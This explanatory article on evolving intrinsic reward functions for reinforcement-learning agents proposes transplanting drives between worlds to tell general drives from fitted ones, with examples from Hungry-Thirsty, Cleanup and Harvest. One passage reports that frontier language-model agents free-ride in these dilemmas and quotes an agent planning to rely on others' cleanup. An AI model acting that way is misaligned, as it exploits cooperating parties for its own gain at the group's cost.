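# Cross-environment transfer as a test of whether an evolved drive is general

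## Drives found by search, and what it means to transplant one

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score for its behaviour. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces this score, but a computer can also search for one. It tries many candidate rules, lets a fresh program learn from each, and keeps the rules whose learners end up doing best. A rule found this way works rather like an animal's inborn drive, in that it exists before learning starts, stays the same for life, and shapes what the learner comes to do.

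Some of these drives seem to concern other agents, for instance by rewarding an agent when its companions do well. Such a drive may be general, meaning that it rewards a relation to other agents that still holds when the details of the world change. Or it may be fitted, meaning that it raises performance only through some peculiarity of the world where the search ran. One way to test this is to move the drive, unchanged, to another world and see whether new agents still benefit from it. Researchers developed the ideas behind this test with single agents alone in tiny worlds, and most of the evidence on transfer still concerns drives that are not social.

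### Rewards and where they come from

An *agent* is a program that acts in an environment. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The reward function is the rule that produces this number from states and actions, or from their whole history. The agent's *policy* is its way of choosing an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to collect more reward over time. The *learner* is the machinery that does this, including the learning algorithm, the table or neural network that stores the results, and the set of actions the agent can take.

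Several of the early experiments use an algorithm called Q-learning, and one line of arithmetic shows how a reward gets into behaviour. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates how much reward will follow, in total, from doing a in s. After each step the agent revises it:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state)]

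Here r is the reward just received, α is the learning rate, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later reward count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes acts at random to explore. Value spreads backwards through the table, first to the states next to a rewarding one and then to their neighbours, so learning is slow when the reward is many steps away.

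The procedure does not depend on where r comes from. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis point out that every reward signal in an animal arises inside the body, even the one that follows a meal, so "inside" and "outside" are poor labels for kinds of reward. They also reject the idea that curiosity and play are rewarding only because the animal has learned to associate them with food, because children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to form the association. On their account, evolution built in these motives because they helped with survival and reproduction in the long run. Hunger serves the same ends more directly, and differs from these motives in degree.

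These working definitions are enough for experiments. *Extrinsic reward* defines the task, such as points for apples collected. *Intrinsic reward* is what a drive adds to the extrinsic reward, or replaces it with, while the agent learns. A *drive* is a reward function that a person or a search chooses before the agent begins to learn and that does not change during the agent's lifetime. It may use the agent's history as input, so the reward it gives can vary even though the function stays the same.

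*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) separates the reward by which the designer judges the agent from the reward that guides the agent's behaviour. Sorg's example is chess, where the designer wants an agent that wins, but a reward for winning arrives once per game and is hard to learn from. A reward for taking the opponent's queen arrives more often and may help the agent win, even though taking queens is not the goal. Separating the two rewards helps when the agent is limited in some way that stops it from doing well on the designer's reward alone.

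### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of a drive into a well-defined search. They distinguish reward from *fitness*, the score used to evaluate a drive, such as the number of meals eaten in a lifetime. The agent learns only from reward, and fitness is used after the agent's lifetime ends.

The search has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a new agent with an untrained policy enters an environment and learns from a candidate drive for one lifetime, and the fitness function then scores the agent's history. The experimenter repeats this in many environments and averages the scores. The outer loop, or *outer search*, compares the averages and keeps the drives that did well. Each policy is discarded at the end of its agent's lifetime, so only drives pass from one round to the next.

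Singh and colleagues (2009) tried every candidate on a long list, but evolution or gradient ascent can also do the search. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) selects rewards through simulated births and deaths, and lists the 2009 work among earlier attempts with a single agent.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the full definition, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

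best drive for agent A = the r in R that maximizes the expected value of F(h)

R is the set of reward functions that agent A can compute. A lives in an environment drawn at random from some distribution while learning from r, and F scores the resulting history h. The expectation averages over both the draw of the environment and the chance events of A's life.

The set R includes the reward based directly on fitness, so the best drive in R can never do worse than that reward on average, though it may well do no better. According to the 2010 article, rewarding fitness directly would eventually lead to the fittest policy if the environment never changed, the agent lived long enough, and its algorithm were sure to converge. Real agents don't live that long. Fitness also counts the whole life, including the early part when the agent acts poorly, so a drive that speeds up learning can raise fitness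 even if the final policy is no better.

In one experiment in the 2010 article, an agent searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that it cannot see until it stands on the same square. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent plans with a model that wrongly treats its current observation as complete information, so it expects food where it has found food before and gets stuck, however long it lives. When rewarded only for eating, it ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best drive, the average was 408.7. That drive put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the agent had not taken recently in its current position. The drive looks like curiosity, and it compensates for a faulty model. It may not do much for an agent that remembers which corridors it has just checked.

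So the best drive found by the search always depends on the agent, and it also depends on the life the agent leads. In a second experiment, called Boxes, food sits in two boxes and escapes one step after the agent opens them. Singh and colleagues ran the search once with lives of 10,000 steps and food throughout, and once with lives of 20,000 steps and food only in the second half. Both searches favoured opening boxes. In the first, the best drive gave a hungry agent a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box, while in the second it only reduced the penalty for being hungry from 0.05 to 0.01. Lifespan and the timing of food changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them changed the best drive.

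The third dependence is on the distribution of environments, and the average in the definition can hide failures in some of them. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) ran their own search on Boxes, using gradient ascent and a slightly different learning algorithm. Their drive reached a total fitness of 13,833, against 13,374 for a drive from exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple handmade reward, so by the definition it was the best of the three. It achieved that total by making agents learn very fast in some arrangements of the boxes, while leaving them unable to learn in others. Anyone who transplanted it would be moving a drive that already failed in part of its *home world*, the environments, learners and partners among which the search selected it.

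### The Hungry-Thirsty world

The standard example comes from the 2009 paper. The world is a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another. One of the twelve possible arrangements is picked at random at the start of each life and stays fixed until the end. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. It relieves hunger for one step. Drinking relieves thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking does not raise it directly.

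The agent can't eat while thirsty, and a drink relieves thirst for ten steps on average. By Dabney and Barto's count, two corners of this grid are between 5 and 15 steps apart. An agent that drinks and walks straight to the food will therefore arrive able to eat about 60% of the time when the food and water are closest together, and about 20% of the time when they are farthest apart.

Each candidate drive assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 candidates, using Q-learning agents that lived for 75,000 steps. They compared the best drive with rewards that track fitness. Those rewards can have one value when the agent is hungry and another when it is not, but they cannot depend on thirst.

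| State of the agent | Best drive found | Reward that tracks fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | low value |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 | same low value |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 | high value |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 | same high value |

Many of the candidates beat the best reward that tracks fitness, and the winner kept its lead throughout the lifetime. The two small numbers at the top matter most: a hungry agent loses 0.05 per step while thirsty and 0.01 otherwise, so a drink brings an immediate gain of 0.04 per step. Without that gain, the agent learns the use of water only slowly, as value spreads back through the table from the food corner to the water corner. The gap between 1.0 and 0.5 matters little because the agent is so rarely not hungry.

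The negative rewards help because they make the agent explore. Its table of action values starts near zero, so an action that has earned a slightly negative reward looks worse than one the agent has never tried. A reward of zero for everything except being not-hungry doesn't encourage exploration in this way. It did very badly, and Singh and colleagues presume this is why.

Every drive that beat the best fitness-tracking reward penalized thirst, and performance peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Drives that made relief from thirst too attractive produced agents that stayed near the water and seldom ate.

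A search that scored only eating produced a preference for water, but this result is less robust than it looks. When Dabney and Barto tested the winning drive in their own experiments, they also tried a plain reward of 1.0 for becoming not-hungry and −0.1 for everything else. The plain reward has no term for thirst, yet both it and the winning drive slightly outperformed the reward found by their gradient search. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, ran a modified version in which agents learned over 2,000 short episodes of 200 steps each. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best of their 5,196 candidates gave −0.05 in both hungry states, with no extra penalty for thirst. With a discount factor of 0.5, a different drive scored best. Their candidates included no pair of values exactly 0.04 apart, so the comparison with the 2009 result is loose.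 Still, the preference for water seems to depend partly on how the original agents learned.

None of the 3,240 candidates could refer to the agent's position, so none could encode where the food was. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) loosened this restriction. It evolved reward functions with genetic programming, which breeds small programs by mutation and selection. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, evolution found a better drive than the exhaustive search had, since it was not limited to a fixed list of values. With the agent's two coordinates as extra inputs, the search lagged until about the tenth generation and then found a slightly better drive still.

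Niekum then added meaningless inputs: two random whole numbers between 0 and 4 in one run, and four in another. Progress slowed only a little, and Niekum concludes that the search quickly learned to ignore them. Noise has no connection with fitness, so selection weeds out drives that respond to it. But selection will favour a drive that uses an input correlated with success, even if that correlation holds only in the home world. The coordinates may be such an input. Food and water always lie in corners of this grid, and a drive that has absorbed its map could be worth less on another.

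In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) expect a search for rewards to be most useful in varied environments, in changing environments, and when agents have short lives. W. Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, comments in its entry for the paper that the improvement seems slight when the environment stays the same and larger when it changes or the agents die young.

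### Moving a drive

Singh and colleagues interpret the drive as capturing what all the environments have in common: food and water exist, thirst comes back, and thirst prevents eating. They interpret the agent's learned values and policy as capturing what is particular to one environment, especially which corners to visit. For example, the policy they print moves the agent back and forth along the corridor between its food and its water, and is mostly random in the rooms the agent seldom enters.

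If the water is moved to another corner, the old policy sends the agent to a dry square to drink. The old drive still rewards relief from thirst wherever the water is, so a new agent learning from scratch can use it to find the new place. A reward may also still apply after changes that make a policy unusable. A policy trained on six particular actions cannot control a body with ten, but a drive that depends only on hunger and thirst applies in any world where an agent gets hungry and thirsty.

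This is only a reason for hope, since some learned rewards cannot train a new policy from scratch. A drive absorbs the features its environments share, including numbers as well as relations. If thirst returned after two steps instead of ten, a penalty of 0.04 might be quite wrong, even though water would matter more. The early papers did not test for transfer. They scored drives on environments drawn from the same set used to select them, which tests how well a drive handles variation within that set. The 2010 article by Singh and colleagues says that the implications for transfer remain to be explored, and Niekum suggests that evolved rewards may one day help with it.

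To test a drive outside its home world, an experimenter can *transplant* it:

1. Freeze the drive, including all its constants.
2. Discard the policies and value estimates of the agents that trained with it.
3. Change one part of the setting. The changed setting is the *target world*.
4. Train new agents from scratch on the frozen drive in the target world.
5. Compare their fitness with that of agents that trained there on a baseline, usually the extrinsic reward alone, and with that of agents that had a good reference reward for the target world.

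The second step matters because an old policy could carry useful habits into the new world, and their benefits would be attributed to the drive. The third keeps a failure interpretable, because if the map and the learning algorithm both change, nobody can tell which change caused it. Without the comparison in the last step, any drive would look good in an easy target world. The *transfer score* measures the share of the gap between the baseline and the reference reward that the transplanted drive closes.

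In the original experiments, Singh and colleagues evaluated each candidate drive with the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best, chosen from a coarse set. An experimenter who does the same in the target world has to tune the baseline this way too, or part of the drive's advantage will come from tuning.

A transfer test can change the environment, for example by using a larger grid, a faster thirst or a different task. It can also change the learner, by using another algorithm, another discount factor, or a neural network in place of a table. This would probably be the hardest test for the bird's appetite for novelty, since its value came from a flaw in one kind of planner. Or the test can change the *partner population*, the other agents with which the tested agent interacts. A drive that rewards an agent when its companions do well might depend on companions that help in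 return, and new companions may not. We can't learn about this from the thirsty agent or the bird, because each lives alone.

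## A drive toward other players, evolved in two games

When an environment has more than one agent, a drive can reward an agent for what happens to another. This makes the search harder, because a drive that helps the group may hurt the agent that has it. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) evolved such drives in two games and got a different drive in each. They did not test either drive in the other game. A smaller experiment eight years earlier had also omitted this test.

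### Two foragers

In *Emerging Social Awareness* (2011), Sequeira, Melo and colleagues applied the search of Singh and colleagues to two agents looking for food on a small grid. An agent is full for one step after it eats, and becomes hungry if it goes 30 steps without food. Its extrinsic reward is 1 when full, −0.15 when hungry and 0 otherwise. Both agents have the same drive, and its fitness is the sum of their extrinsic rewards over 100,000 steps.

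The drive adds two social rewards for taking turns. An agent that was the last to eat and is now at a food source gets 1 for leaving the food alone and −1 for eating again. The *internal* reward applies whether or not the other agent is there. The *external* reward applies only when the other agent is on the same square and trying to eat, so it works like a companion's approval or disapproval. The search could change only how much each reward weighs, not what it responds to.

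Sequeira and colleagues ran the search separately in three worlds. In the single-food world, whichever agent eats restarts much closer to the food than the other does, so that agent can keep getting there first. The equal-resource world has a second food source, which lets both agents eat at once. The stronger-agent world has one food source, and both agents start equally far from it, but one of them wins every clash.

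| World | Best weights (extrinsic, external, internal) | Fitness with best weights | Fitness with extrinsic reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single food | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2,355.8 | −4,029.9 |
| Equal resource | 0.20, 0.80, 0.00 | 13,969.9 | 13,629.1 |
| Stronger agent | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 8,019.2 | 441.7 |

The social rewards made an enormous difference where the agents had to compete for food, but with two food sources they added only 2.5% to fitness. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that agents learn to disregard each other's needs when food is plentiful. That fits the fitness figures but seems inconsistent with the weights, since the external reward got 0.80 in the two-source world, its highest weight in any of the three worlds. Perhaps the weight hardly mattered there, because two agents with a source each seldom meet over the same food. If so, selection barely constrained the weight,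 and the drive would take full effect once those agents were moved to the single-food world. Sequeira and colleagues report no results for any of the six possible moves between the three worlds.

### Cleanup and Harvest

The games that Wang and colleagues used are larger. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the rules in detail. Five players move around a grid for 1,000 steps, and each sees only a 15 × 15 window around itself. A player gets 1 point for each apple it eats. Players can also fine each other with a beam that takes 1 point from the player who uses it and 50 from the player it hits.

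In *Cleanup*, players eat apples that grow in a field, which gets its water from a river elsewhere on the map. Waste builds up in the river and slows the apples' growth, stopping it altogether above a certain level. Each episode starts just above that level, so no apples grow until someone cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps the cleaner away from the apples, so each player does best by staying in the field while others clean.

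In *Harvest*, which has no river, players must avoid picking too many apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing a new apple if at least three apples remain within two squares, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. The average wait for a new apple therefore rises from 20 steps to 50 to 200, and once players strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends. But if one player leaves the last apples in a patch, another may take them.

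Cleanup is a *public goods dilemma*, in which somebody has to give something up to provide what everyone uses. Harvest is a *commons dilemma*, in which everyone has to hold back from using up what they share. To confirm that both are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues compared what a cooperator and a defector earn for each possible number of cooperators among the other players. They created the two types by restricting what some players could do. Cooperators in Harvest could not take apples from thin patches, and defectors in Cleanup could not clean. Both games met the conditions for a social dilemma, which are that a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors, that a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors, and that for some number of cooperators a player earns more by defecting. Defection also rewards a player immediately, while the damage builds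 up slowly and falls on everybody, so it is hard to learn from by trial and error.

The temptation affects large models as well as small neural networks. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports tests of current frontier models on extended versions of both games. None fully resolved either dilemma, and one agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

### Inequity aversion, a drive made by hand

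Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a drive from economics. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes, in either direction, and their formula accounts for a good deal of behaviour in bargaining and public goods experiments. For five players it reads:

reward = extrinsic reward − (α/4) × (total amount by which others are ahead) − (β/4) × (total amount by which others are behind)

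"Ahead" and "behind" refer to a running total of recent reward that fades with time, because two players rarely eat on the same step. The α term crudely models envy, and the β term crudely models guilt. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Then, if one other player is 2 points ahead and the rest are level, an envious player loses 5/4 × 2 = 2.5 at every step, more than the reward from two apples. The envious player can close the gap immediately by giving up 1 point to fine the leader 50.

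In Harvest, a single envious player among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined players while they were eating too fast. The fines also destroyed much of what the group earned. Guilt made only a small difference in Harvest, where the signal was noisy and nothing in particular relieved the guilt.

In Cleanup, by contrast, guilt helped. A guilty player can shrink its lead by going off to clean, which grows apples for the others, and in groups of five guilty players, two cleaned consistently. But guilt worked only when enough of the group had it, because selfish players exploit guilty ones. Envy didn't help, because a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

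When Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward, its benefit disappeared. Much of the drive's benefit therefore seems to come from timing, because it immediately penalises behaviour whose harm comes later. It is also one formula in name only, since a different half of it produced the benefit in each game.

### A drive made by evolution

Wang and colleagues replaced the formula with a very small neural network, the *reward network*, and let evolution set its numbers. Each player receives its extrinsic reward plus an intrinsic reward u:

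u = v · ReLU(Wf + b)

Here f is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with the player's own number always first. W and b turn this list into two sums, each a weighted total of the five numbers plus a constant. ReLU replaces a negative sum with zero. The two results are the network's *hidden units*, and the output is their sum, weighted by v. Evolution set 14 numbers in total, with ten in W, two in b and two in v.

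Wang and colleagues tried two versions of f. The backward-looking version uses a running total of each player's recent extrinsic reward. The total shrinks by 2.5% at each step before the latest reward is added, so an apple counts for about half as much after 27 steps. The forward-looking version uses each player's own learned estimate of the reward it will receive.

This design could produce something close to inequity aversion, though nothing in the search favoured it. A hidden unit with a negative weight on the player's own number and positive weights on the others' would switch on when the others are ahead, and a negative number in v would turn that into a penalty.

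The outer search ran while the players were learning. It used *population-based training*, which trains many agents at once and periodically replaces weak ones with slightly altered copies of strong ones. Each of 500 simultaneous episodes drew its five players from a population of 50 policies.

The result depended heavily on how the search scored the reward networks. Suppose each player has its own reward network, players are matched at random, and a network survives if its owner collects a lot of reward. A network that sends its owner to the river will lose out to networks whose owners stay in the field, even if it increases the whole group's reward. Evolutionary theory predicts that altruism will not evolve under these conditions.

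Matching cooperators with cooperators changes the prediction. Each player still had its own reward network, and selection still depended on the player's own return. But Wang and colleagues first ranked the players by how cooperative they had recently been, then grouped players of similar rank. In Cleanup the ranking used the time a player had spent cleaning in the last episode, so players who cleaned mostly met others who cleaned. In Harvest it used how far a player's return fell below the group's average.

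The shared regime uses no ranking. It keeps separate populations of policies and reward networks. For each episode, it picks five policies at random and gives them all the same reward network. Each policy's fitness is its own return, while the reward network's fitness is the total return of the five players. Since all five players have the same drive, drives no longer compete within a group, and a drive that makes its group productive will spread.

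| Reward network | Matching | Fitness of the network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | about 0 | about 400 |
| None | Cooperators together | – | no improvement | no improvement |
| One per player | Random | Player's own return | no improvement | moderately better |
| One per player | Cooperators together | Player's own return | very high | very high |
| One shared by five players | Random | Group's total return | very high | very high |

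The figures are points per episode for the whole group. In Harvest, the group scores 400 if the players pick apples as fast as they can until the patches are gone.

Matching cooperators with one another didn't help unless they had a social reward to learn from, and social rewards helped little when players were selected on their own returns. The shared network performed about as well as the inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues without needing a formula from economics, and about as well as matching cooperators without anyone having to know who the cooperators were.

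These results are for the backward-looking version. The forward-looking version beat the baseline when the players shared a network, but it was generally worse and less stable than the backward-looking one, probably because players must learn to predict their rewards before such a drive is useful. In Harvest it also led to more fines and less equal returns.

### Different weights in the two games

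After 150 million training steps, Wang and colleagues examined the shared networks of the backward-looking version. In Cleanup, one of the two numbers in v was close to zero, so the network's output depended almost entirely on a single hidden unit. In Harvest, both numbers were large and had opposite signs. The constants in b showed a similar pattern. The weights in W tended to be positive but otherwise arbitrary. Wang and colleagues attribute this to random matching, which changed a player's companions from one episode to the next and so left little to gain from treating them differently from one another.

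Wang and colleagues conclude that the games need different social preferences. In Cleanup, players only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding, since a player who benefits when others eat has a reason to clean. In Harvest, other players' eating also depletes the apples, and they suggest that the drive there needed a more complex form to keep others from over-exploiting them.

A made-up example shows how two weights of opposite sign could do this. Let T be a weighted total of everyone's recent reward. Suppose one hidden unit gives T + 1, and the other gives T − 5 when T is above 5 and zero otherwise. With weights v = (1, −2), the intrinsic reward rises to 6 at T = 5, then falls, and becomes negative once T passes 11. Players with this drive are rewarded when the group eats at a moderate rate and penalized when it eats too fast.

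Opposite signs would also let the network compare players. If one unit gives more weight to the player's own reward and the other to everybody else's, subtracting one from the other gives something more like inequity aversion. Finding out which of the two drives evolved in Harvest would require running the network over many inputs, because the signs alone are not enough to tell. There is less doubt about Cleanup, where a single unit with positive weights cannot compare players, so the drive rewarded what the group ate, including the player's own share.

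More recent evidence suggests that Harvest may not need the extra part. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested several hand-made social rewards in Clean Up and in Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with seven players. The simplest rewards an agent in proportion to the average recent reward of the others. With a weight tuned for each game, agents with this reward ate 1,530 apples in Clean Up, more than any other group, and earned more than twice the return of selfish agents in Commons Harvest. The apples were shared unevenly, since the lowest-scoring agent in Clean Up earned nothing and one agent in Commons Harvest got nearly all the extra apples. But Wang and colleagues selected their shared networks on the group's total, and by that measure a reward for others' success was enough in both games.

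Inequity aversion did much worse in the same tests. In Commons Harvest, agents that knew each other's true rewards and disliked inequality nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's return averaged −1,935. Envy had helped Hughes and colleagues' agents in this kind of game. The cause of the difference is hard to isolate because the learning algorithm, the number of players and their field of view had all changed, and Mohamed and colleagues had retuned the weights. Transplanting the 2019 networks might produce equally surprising results. Their weights differ, but each might still work in the other game, and only a transplant could show whether it would.

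### What the 2019 experiment left open

That transplant would have been easy to set up because both reward networks take the same input, five recent rewards with the player's own first. The Cleanup network could therefore be used in Harvest unchanged. The baseline there would be the return of 400, and the reference would be the return of new players trained with Harvest's own network. Wang and colleagues do not report running this test in either direction.

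Unlike Singh and colleagues, they also did not judge their drives on fresh learners. When a copy of a strong policy replaced a weak one, it kept everything the original had learned. So late in the search, a reward network was working with players who already knew how to clean or to leave apples alone. Such a network may be good at maintaining cooperation but poor at starting it, and this weakness would not show in its fitness.

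Each policy received its latest intrinsic reward as an input, alongside its view of the grid, so the reward network's output could help a player both as something to maximize and as information. For example, a player in the Cleanup field whose intrinsic reward is falling can tell that the group is eating less, even if the others are out of sight. New learners would need the same input, or the transplant would remove part of what the drive did in the original game.

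The drive took every player's exact reward as input at every step. Wang and colleagues chose this to separate the effects of evolution from those of signal quality, and they suggest later replacing the exact rewards with a noisier signal, such as a smile or a frown. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that direct access to others' rewards may not be feasible in realistic settings.

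Mohamed and colleagues show that agents can sometimes manage without access to one another's true rewards. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward, then applies that prediction to what it sees another agent do. This produced about as many apples as the true rewards did in Clean Up, but it worked less well in Commons Harvest. When the agents could see only part of the map, their version of inequity aversion collapsed. The cause was a term that estimates how well each agent is about to do, and adding that term to agents with the true rewards ruined their cooperation too.

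The 2019 design does favour a general drive in one way, because each reward network served many different combinations of five policies and so could not survive by exploiting the habits of one group. Wang and colleagues built the two populations separately for this reason, and they say this forced the networks to generalize to a wide range of policies.

The variety was limited, however, because all the policies came from one population that had learned in one game. Five players always shared one reward network, so no player had a partner with a different drive, and it remains unknown how the drive would work with unfamiliar partners.

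### Later searches for social rewards

Cleanup and Harvest have become standard benchmarks, according to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), but in much of the work on them, researchers still design social rewards by hand. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism with fairness and applies both to other players' expected future rewards. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) gives players an aversion to having a worse reputation than their peers.

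*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) uses human data to set the weight of a guilt penalty, which it then applies in a lottery game for two agents. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) estimates from recorded behaviour how much each agent cares about the others. Its method assigns each agent a single level of altruism toward all partners. A transfer test would have to check, among other things, whether that level stays the same when the partner changes.

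*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) is the closest successor to the evolutionary approach. Instead of the two games, it simulates two species whose members are born, learn, breed and die. A prey animal inherits four reward weights, for eating, for moving, for seeing other prey and for seeing predators. There is no fitness formula. Animals that gather enough energy have offspring, which inherit the weights with small mutations. The offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, so every drive has to work for a newborn with a random neural network. This removes one of the main doubts about the 2019 result.

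The social weight depended on the world. In most runs with the standard settings, prey evolved a positive reward for seeing other prey, which makes them gather in groups. When predators could catch prey from a wider angle, the weight went up. When food was scarcer, more prey had a negative weight and kept to themselves. In a world with harmful pits but no predators, the weight was negative in every run that Kanagawa and Doya report. The animals there also evolved a positive reward for seeing the pits, probably because uneaten food piled up around the pits.

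Chance mattered as well. In one of the standard runs, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One stayed in groups, while the other avoided company and turned away from predators more sharply. The two coexisted for millions of steps before the solitary lineage became the larger. So one world can support opposite social drives at the same time, and a positive weight found in one run may be weak evidence of what the world requires. Kanagawa and Doya compare drives that evolved in different worlds, but they don't give a drive from one world to newborns in another and raise them there.

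Some agents learn social rewards within their own lifetimes. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent learns how much reward to give the others for their actions. It estimates how the reward will change their behaviour and, through that, its own return. In Cleanup this led to a near-optimal division of labour. In work by Kong and colleagues, agents give away part of their own reward, and give more to players whose actions have helped them. These rewards keep changing as the agents learn, so they are not drives, though one could freeze the rule for giving them after training and then move it to another environment.

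Language models can now write reward functions too. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, use them to search for reward programs for teams of agents, and *LERO* (2025) improves such programs by evolution. Their tasks are cooperative, so a drive can succeed without having to resolve any conflict between the individual and the group. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) runs an automated search in Cleanup, but the search improves a system that writes policies and does not change the rewards. The drives found by search in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) were tested on a task that the search had not used, but they reward events that don't involve other agents, such as picking up an object.

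No one seems to have transplanted an evolved social drive between games like these yet. Mohamed and colleagues come nearest. The form of their rewards is hand-designed, but they used a search to choose the weights, then froze them and trained new agents from scratch with eight new random seeds. Most of their tests kept the same game, but in one they changed Clean Up so that two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, and kept the old weights. Agents that judged the others by their own reward produced about as much as agents that knew the true rewards, and left the poorest agent better off. Mohamed and colleagues did not tune new weights for the changed game, so there is no reference reward for calculating a transfer score.

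## General drives and fitted drives, and why one world cannot tell them apart

Players with an evolved reward network did very well in Cleanup and in Harvest, but we can't tell from their scores whether either network was general or fitted. Within a single game, both kinds of drive can produce the same behaviour and fitness.

### Two definitions

Every drive rewards some event, such as a companion eating an apple. That event normally raised fitness in the home world, or selection would not have kept the drive. Transfer depends on whether that benefit relied on the details of the home world.

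A drive is *general* relative to a set of worlds if it rewards an event that has the same kind of effect on other agents in every world of the set. The event and its effect together are the relation that the drive rewards. A drive is *fitted* if the event it rewards raises fitness only because of some peculiarity of the home world.

The reward for seeing pits in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation is probably a fitted drive, though not a social one. Without the uneaten food around the pits, this reward would only lead animals into danger.

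Generality is defined relative to a set of worlds because almost any drive can fail under some change. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) defines a related property relative to a set of *dynamics*, the rules by which actions change the state. A learned reward is *disentangled* if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics in the set. This is stricter than generality, because a reward given for the right event but in the wrong amount can still produce the wrong policy.

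### Properties that look like generality

A fitted drive can match or even beat a general one in the world where they evolved, because a shortcut that works only in that world may be quicker to learn from. High fitness there is easy to mistake for generality because it is what the search measures.

A drive can also help with almost any task without being about other agents. The drive for novelty that helped the worm-hunting agent might help players find the river in Cleanup or a fresh patch in Harvest. If so, it would transfer between the two games, and an experimenter who looked only at fitness could mistake it for a social drive.

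A drive is not general just because it resembles a human one. Inequity aversion is modelled on human behaviour, yet it failed badly when Mohamed and colleagues tried it in Commons Harvest. A drive unlike anything in human psychology could still reward a relation that holds in many worlds.

### A constructed example

In an invented example, two agents live beside a river. Each time one agent, the cleaner, cleans the river, 2 apples grow and its companion eats them. The cleaner could have picked 0.6 apples in the same time. Each apple gives 1 point of extrinsic reward to whoever eats it, and fitness is the pair's total reward. Each cleaning therefore adds 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 points to fitness, but a cleaner motivated only by its own extrinsic reward won't clean, because it would lose 0.6 points.

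Drive A rewards the cleaner with 0.5 for each apple that its companion eats. Drive B rewards it with 1 for each cleaning action. In this world, both rewards come to 1 per cleaning, which is more than the 0.6 the agent loses by cleaning, so an agent with either drive cleans at every opportunity. The two agents behave identically, and no amount of data from this world could show which drive an agent has.

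Now suppose the soil dies and cleaning grows nothing. Drive A gives a reward of 0 for cleaning, and its agent stops once it has learned this. Drive B still gives a reward of 1, so its agent keeps cleaning, and the pair loses 0.6 points each time.

Drive A can also fail. Suppose the soil grows apples but is contaminated, so that each apple takes 1 point from the companion, who can't tell bad apples from good ones and keeps eating. Drive A still gives its agent a reward of 1 per cleaning, so the agent keeps feeding the companion apples that harm it. The drive rewards the companion's eating, which was a stand-in for the companion's benefit in the home world. A drive C could instead add 0.5 for each point of extrinsic reward the companion gains and subtract 0.5 for each point it loses. In the home world, it would be indistinguishable from A and B.

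| World | Effect of one cleaning on fitness | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home: 2 good apples | +1.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor soil: 1 good apple | +0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dead soil: no apples | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contaminated soil: 2 harmful apples | −2.6 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The cleaner cleans whenever its drive gives a reward above 0.6. Drive A is general relative to worlds that differ in how apples grow, but fitted relative to worlds that differ in what apples do to the eater. Drive C works under both changes, but it would fail if the companion's extrinsic reward stopped measuring what was good for the companion. The reward networks of Wang and colleagues resemble C in that they take other players' rewards as input rather than the apples themselves.

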